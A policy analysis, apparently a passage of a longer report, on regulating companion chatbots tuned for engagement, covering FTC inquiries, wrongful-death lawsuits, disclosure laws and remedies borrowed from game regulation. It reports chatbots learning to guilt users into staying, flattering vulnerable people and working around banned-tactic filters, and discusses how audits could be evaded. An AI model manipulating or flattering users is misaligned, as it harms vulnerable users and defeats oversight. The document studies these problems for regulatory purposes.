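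Britain has concentrated on sexual and romantic uses. The government plans to require age checks for chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* reports that it also plans to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for minors on chatbots more widely. Critics worry that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots could miss general companion apps that foster emotional dependence, according to the law firm CMS. Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", a plan critics call "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

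### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The agency asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, turn users' messages into replies, and test for harm before and after release.

Companies were required to answer the orders, but the FTC issued them under its power to study industries, which doesn't require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency was well placed to learn whether companies use return visits or message counts in training. The answers are confidential, and the FTC appears to have published no report on them. It can use what it learns to open investigations, but no public case about training chatbots for engagement appears to have followed.

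In January 2025, advocacy groups accused Replika of deceptive marketing and of designing its companions to make users emotionally dependent, in a 67-page complaint to the FTC. The complaint was a request for the agency to act, not a case brought by the FTC.

### Lawsuits that allege design for engagement

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed them to seem human and to make children dependent. The company said it took users' safety seriously and argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

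The company stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. These cases settled without a court ruling on whether the chatbots had been tuned to hold children's attention.

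The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through features such as memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

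In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and another legal group brought seven more cases against OpenAI, also alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

These plaintiffs have better evidence of tuning than the players who sued Electronic Arts, because they can cite OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But that version was available for only a few days, so a plaintiff must show that the model in use at the time had a similar defect and that it contributed to the death. That contribution is difficult to prove when the person was already in crisis.

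Plaintiffs who claim that a product was defectively designed generally do not have to prove that the company intended harm. This makes product liability a promising basis for lawsuits over behaviour a chatbot learned in training, because a court can ask whether the company should have trained or tested the chatbot differently. Plaintiffs can also demand training records and internal messages, but the public may never see them, because companies often obtain confidentiality orders and cases often settle before trial.

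### Whether companies must disclose the training signals

No law in force in the EU, the United States or China clearly requires a company to tell users which engagement signals it used to train a chatbot or how it weighted them. A few laws require something close.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including data used for later fine-tuning. The summary must describe the types of labels in the data. A company that trained a model on replies labelled with thumbs-up clicks, or with whether the user wrote back, arguably has to mention those labels. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company might satisfy it with a phrase like "user feedback".

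European data protection law requires companies to tell people why they process personal data. A company that trains on conversations must therefore say so, but it can usually describe the purpose as "improving our models" without explaining what counts as an improvement. Regulators can ask for more detail. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

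China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover systems that generate content, prohibit algorithms that induce addiction. They also require providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms, but a provider could describe the purpose in general terms without disclosing what the algorithm is rewarded for.

The AI Act contains the most specific duty. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If asked, they must give this record to the EU's AI Office, which supervises such models, or to national authorities. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The record should include any reward for predicted return visits, but users have no right to see the record.

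Companies that make companion apps may avoid even this duty. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that adapts another firm's model generally becomes responsible for such documentation only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original, and tuning for engagement normally needs far less. The documentation could also leave out how a company chooses between finished versions. A company that trains three chatbots without any engagement reward and releases the one that brings back the most users can truthfully write that it did not design any of them to optimise for return visits.

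## Which remedies from games could work for conversational AI

Regulators have made game companies publish odds, had laboratories inspect gambling machines, and fined companies that misled players. Whether similar measures would work for chatbots depends on how closely hidden manipulation in chatbots resembles hidden manipulation in games.

### Where the comparison holds

Companies in both industries tune software to raise engagement. Electronic Arts picked puzzle boards to maximise the number of rounds people played, and Chai Research picked replies it predicted would get another message. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act: Why we need an ambitious DFA*, trace manipulative design to a conflict of interest between companies that want people's time, attention and money and people who want to make their own choices. They find this conflict across digital services, so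 a rule aimed at one product would leave the cause in place.

Neither game players nor chatbot users can see what the software did, because they see only one board or reply and not the alternatives. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), concludes that fairness "cannot rely on individual vigilance".

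Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, points out that a chatbot's operator knows a great deal about how people use it, while parents and regulators have nothing comparable. He adds that a chatbot may flatter lonely people who want validation and still give balanced answers to factual questions. An average over all users could hide the flattery, just as it can hide personalised odds in games.

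These writers mostly compare chatbots with social media, or treat all digital services together. Within games, the closest match to a tuned chatbot is adaptive difficulty or matchmaking, where software adjusts each person's experience and the company publishes no baseline. This limits what regulators can borrow from games, because nearly all their experience with disclosure comes from loot boxes, which are a poorer match.

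### Where it breaks down

A loot box has a short list of possible results, so the company can publish the probability of each. A language model also gives every possible reply a probability, but there are too many replies to list. If a model had only ten plausible choices for each word of a 50-word reply, it could write 10⁵⁰ different replies, and users would learn nothing from the probability of any one of them. The nearest equivalent is to publish how often the chatbot behaves in a certain way, such as discouraging people from leaving. Someone has to define that behaviour and count it, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline replies.

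Harm is also harder to define. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of people. The same warmth can also help. Goutbeek cites clinical studies in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list.

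A chatbot company may not know about the behaviour, and it cannot disclose a tendency that it has never found in its model. Nexon, by contrast, knew that it had cut the odds of its Cubes.

The strongest objection is that being engaging can be part of being useful. A good language tutor brings students back every day. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) warn in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* that careless rules could remove features that most people use responsibly and push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support for the project from Apple, TikTok and Tencent, among others. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the point about tutors is right.

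Engagement is not necessarily a good measure of usefulness. Goutbeek describes a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which people assigned to use AI more often reported no measurable gain in well-being, but a stronger desire to use it. If people can want a product more without benefiting more from it, a company has to measure the benefit separately.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that many chatbot bills copy approaches that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. It prefers transparency and targeted safeguards. The differences above partly support its objection to borrowed remedies. A rule that copied odds disclosure exactly would fail because a chatbot has no odds to disclose. But a chatbot company knows which signals it rewarded and how it chose the version it released, even if it doesn't know what the model learned from those signals. Remedies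 based on what the company knows are more likely to work.

### Publishing the signals

Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want the law to make services disclose the objectives and signals behind their rankings and recommendations. If this applied to chatbots, a company might have to disclose publicly that it predicted whether users would return within a week, gave the prediction a weight of 0.1 in training, and then released the version with the highest retention after 30 days.

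A signal's weight alone could mislead. Suppose a company gives accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.9, and the number of further messages, which ranges from 0 to 40, a weight of 0.1. Accuracy can add at most 0.9 to the reward, while messages can add up to 4. A more informative figure would be how often including the message count changes which reply scores highest. The company could measure this by taking a sample of logged conversations and scoring several draft replies to each, with and without the message count.

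Such a statement would expose a gap between a company's promises and its practice. If a company says it does not optimise for time spent, but its training records contain a reward for session length, a regulator can prosecute the false statement, as it can with false odds.

A company could evade the rule by using vague labels like "user satisfaction", or by removing the signal from the reward and getting the same effect another way. Most of the reward for Meta's AI characters came from annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies, and another company might describe the same process only as "human preference". The rule would therefore have to cover the instructions given to annotators and the criteria for choosing between finished versions. A company that builds its app on someone else's model would also need that supplier's statement.

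Companies may object that rivals would copy their methods, though Meta's researchers published theirs in detail. A more serious weakness is that few users would read the statement or know what to do with it. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat themselves say that disclosure alone cannot counter this kind of pressure. The statement's main readers would be researchers, journalists and regulators, who could use it to decide what to test.

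### Notice when behaviour changes

Nexon posted hundreds of notices about *MapleStory* while hiding the changes that mattered most. An honest notice about a chatbot update would include results from the same tests on the old and new versions. For example, it could show that the chatbot now answers 6% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, up from 2%.

A company can report only what it has tested for, so a notice would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release unless OpenAI had been required to test for it. A company could also avoid giving notice by making changes in small steps. If it must announce any rise of more than one percentage point, ten updates that each add 0.9 points would take the rate from 5% to 14% without a notice. Requiring a comparison with a fixed version from a year earlier would prevent this.

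Notices also matter because users who are attached to a chatbot can be upset when it changes or disappears. Goutbeek recounts that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it, after protests from people who had formed bonds with it. Replika removed erotic role-play, then reversed course when users reacted as if they had lost a partner. Goutbeek proposes that companies prepare plans for retiring a companion and let users take their data elsewhere, which would make it easier to withdraw an unsafe model. Loot box regulation does not face the same difficulty, because players do not campaign to bring back worse odds, while some users will fight to keep a chatbot that may be bad for them.

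### Independent testing before release

A laboratory can test a slot machine by comparing its results with the odds in its software. To test a chatbot for flattery, testers must hold conversations with it and judge the replies, because it has no correct rate of flattery written into it.

Goutbeek's model for this is Euro NCAP, an independent body that has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. At the time, European law required only a basic frontal crash test. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but buyers pay attention to its ratings. After the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Goutbeek cites research finding that five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Part of that difference may come from who buys safer cars and how they drive, but the finding suggests that the ratings reflect real differences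 in safety.

A similar body for companion chatbots would test behaviors such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, flattering people with false beliefs, and responding to a crisis. It would need to test long conversations as well as short ones. In tests that Goutbeek describes, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got ChatGPT to explain self-harm within two minutes, but it wrote a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes. Testers would also need to work in several languages, because a model trained mostly on English may be less safe in others.

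A company may update a chatbot every few weeks, while cars do not change much after they leave the factory. A full examination before each update would delay fixes as well as harmful changes. A workable compromise would be a full examination of each major version and a short, automated set of tests for every update.

The number of test users matters less than who they are. Suppose a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, as in the experiments on targeting by Williams and colleagues, and does so in every conversation with them. The chance that a random sample of *n* users includes none of them is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 users. The table assumes one conversation with each user and testers who always recognise manipulation.

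| Test users | Conversations with manipulation | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random; 2% are targets, manipulated every time | 2% | 149 |
| Drawn at random; 2% are targets, manipulated one time in ten | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Recruited so that 20% are targets, manipulated every time | 20% | 14 |
| Nobody resembles a target | 0% | No number is enough |

The failure in the last row is the most likely. If an auditor hires software testers to chat for ten minutes on new accounts, the sample may include nobody who resembles a lonely user with six months of saved conversations. If the chatbot never manipulates people like these testers, even a million of their conversations won't show whether it manipulates other users.

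Recruiting people who resemble the likely victims works far better than recruiting more people. Auditors can also have another language model play these victims, as Williams and colleagues did, and change one cue at a time. For example, auditors might send the same request 100 times from a character who mentions having no friends and 100 times from a character who doesn't mention it. A clear difference between the two sets of replies would show that the cue affects them. But this method finds only the cues that auditors think to test.

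European law also hinders research on chatbots. Goutbeek explains that researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to get it registered and approved as a medical device, although the same patients already use it freely at home. He wants the law to allow such studies wherever it allows patients to use the chatbot.

A company could evade testing by training its model on the published test questions or by serving a better-behaved version to accounts it recognises as the auditor's. Auditors would therefore need to keep some scenarios secret, use ordinary accounts, and repeat the tests after release.

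### Access to internal experiments

Even a perfect outside test cannot establish whether engagement training caused a manipulative reply, because the model might have learned it from novels. It also cannot measure how months of such replies affect real users. The company can investigate both questions internally by using a holdout group.

The company would train two versions of the chatbot the same way, except that the reward for one would include a measure such as predicted return visits. It would give the version trained without that measure to a randomly chosen holdout group and the other version to everyone else. After six months, it would compare how often each version pressured people to stay. It would also ask users in both groups how they were sleeping and whether they were using the chatbot more than they wanted to.

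Suppose that 10% of people in the holdout group say they use the chatbot more than they want to. Outside that group, the figure is 30% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and 10% among the rest. The overall rate outside the holdout group is then 10.4%, and the company would need about 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional 5% test. If it compared vulnerable users separately, it would need only about 62 of them in each group, which is roughly how many it would find among 3,100 users.

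It must identify these users before the experiment begins, for example with a voluntary questionnaire about loneliness. If it sorted people afterwards by how heavily they had used the chatbot, the chatbot itself would have influenced who was in each group.

Companies already run experiments like this, but they usually measure only engagement, so a regulator would have to specify some of the outcomes to measure. It would also have to check that the holdout version was not built from a model already trained for engagement, because the comparison would then miss the effect of that earlier training.

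Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want authorities to have access to companies' randomised tests, design logs and data on user behaviour. There is a strong case for this, because companies' own summaries have been disappointing. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Albert and colleagues find that, over three rounds of these assessments, the platforms have largely avoided examining their engagement-based designs and concentrated on users who post harmful content.

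Giving regulators access to a company's experiments leaves a loophole, because the company may stop running the ones that could embarrass it. One remedy is to shift the burden of proof, as Albert and colleagues propose. Once there is some sign of an unfair practice, the company would have to explain it and produce the relevant evidence. If outside testers found that a companion app begged 30% of departing users to stay, the company would have to show that its training was not to blame. To do so, it would need to have investigated the question, for example with a good holdout experiment.

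EDRi's paper goes further and proposes that companies should have to prove from the start that their designs are fair. This would cover manipulation that no outsider has noticed, but it would also require the maker of a harmless recipe chatbot to prove that the chatbot doesn't manipulate users. A duty that begins when someone finds evidence of manipulation is easier to justify, provided that independent testers are looking for it.

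### Off switches and who has to use them

The Digital Fairness Act would ban loot boxes for minors but would mainly let users turn off addictive features, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This would let people who enjoy an attentive companion keep it. For a chatbot, the off switch would have to move the user to a second version, trained and selected without engagement signals.

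Domínguez de Olazábal objects that switches for engagement tuning leave the work to users, and compares them with cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to get through that people blamed the privacy rules for the annoyance. If only 5% of a million users ever change the setting, engagement tuning reaches 950,000 people when it is on by default and 50,000 when it is off by default. The people most attached to the chatbot may also be the least likely to change the setting.

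Busch and colleagues accept some of this and suggest safer default settings, especially for minors, and some controls that people set once for a whole device rather than in each app. Device-wide controls would work well for time limits and notifications. But a phone cannot filter flattery out of a sentence, so the chatbot's company would have to provide the switch for learned behaviour such as this.

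A company could discourage people from switching by slowing the untuned version or limiting its memory, then point out that almost nobody chooses it. In its paper, EDRi anticipates a similar trick with personalised services and asks that the alternative remain fully functional. Regulators could check for this by giving both versions the same factual questions and practical tasks.

A company that offers a switch for engagement tuning could study the tuning's effect on well-being by choosing the default setting at random for new users. This would show how the tuning affects people who keep whatever setting they are given. Comparing users who turn it off with users who leave it on would prove little, because the two groups differ in other ways.

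### Banning signals or tactics

A ban on specific tactics is the easiest remedy to explain. Goutbeek would prohibit replies that use guilt to stop someone from leaving, and chatbots that present themselves as in love with the user or able to meet in person. Testers can check for these tactics directly.

But models tend to learn ways around a list of banned tactics during training, as happened with the filter in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. A companion chatbot that may no longer plead with users to stay could learn to say it has one more thing to tell them, a tactic that kept people longer anyway. EDRi's paper proposes two lists, one of tactics that are always illegal and another of high-risk features that need a strong justification. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye belongs on the first list. Hinting that there is more to say might belong on the second, since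 a chatbot sometimes has something important to add, such as a warning about mixing two medicines.

Broad wording can also prohibit useful behaviour. The act would ban repeated prompts to reconsider a choice, and *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), from the technology trade body CCIA, objects that this could cover reminders to turn on stronger login security. The objection is reasonable, and legislators could address it by exempting security and safety warnings.

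A law could act earlier, before the model learns any tactic, by forbidding companies to reward a chatbot during training for session length, message counts or return visits. This would have ruled out Chai's simplest method, but it would also discard useful information, because people sometimes leave when a chatbot's replies are bad.

Companies could also switch to a permitted signal that predicts the forbidden one, such as the heart reactions in Meta's experiment. A ban would be hard to enforce for every chatbot and signal. It makes the most sense where engagement has the least benefit and the danger is greatest, such as in training on conversations with children or people in a crisis.

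Goutbeek also proposes reducing the incentive to seek engagement by restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, or at least banning paid influence inside the replies. He argues that subscription companies have less reason to prolong conversations because they pay for the computing power each reply uses. Restricting advertising could cause some people to lose free access. It would also weaken one incentive but leave another, since a companion app funded by subscriptions still earns more when its users are too attached to cancel. Goutbeek himself describes attachment as a way of locking customers in.

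### The industry's case for flexible rules

Technology companies argue that the EU needs none of these new rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade body, wrote that EU consumer law is based on principles and designed to adapt "without constant legislative revision". Apple, Google and TikTok argued similarly in the Commission's consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. CCIA adds that several authorities would police the same chatbot under different laws.

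A general ban on manipulation suits chatbots especially well because it covers tactics that nobody has yet imagined, whereas a list of forbidden features, like the typing bubbles and avatars in the American bill, quickly goes out of date. Busch and colleagues likewise want rules that vary with the risk and can treat features and users differently over time.

Authorities need facts to apply a flexible principle, and the companies hold those facts. CCIA complains that authorities have yet to enforce the existing rules consistently. This is a fair reason to doubt that new prohibitions would work without better enforcement, but it is not evidence that the existing rules are enough. The two positions are easier to combine than either side suggests, because the law can describe forbidden behaviour in general terms and still specify exactly which records a company must keep, which tests it must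 run and who may see the results.

CCIA also warns about privacy. The act would protect people whose circumstances impair their judgment, and companies might have to monitor users closely to identify those people. Any duty to treat vulnerable users differently during a conversation carries a real risk of this. The risk is much smaller for testing, because auditors can use simulated users and a holdout experiment can rely on volunteers who agree to answer questions about themselves.

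A flexible rule can also fail because of its wording. Busch and colleagues suggest a duty for features that are persuasive, carry a risk of harm and are "aimed predominantly at engagement". Autoplay may fit that description, but a trained chatbot may not. In its experiment, Meta always gave helpfulness more weight than predicted hearts, so it could truthfully say that engagement was not the main aim, even though rewarding hearts lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score. A better test would be whether the engagement signal changed the replies in a way that made users worse off, whatever its share of the reward.
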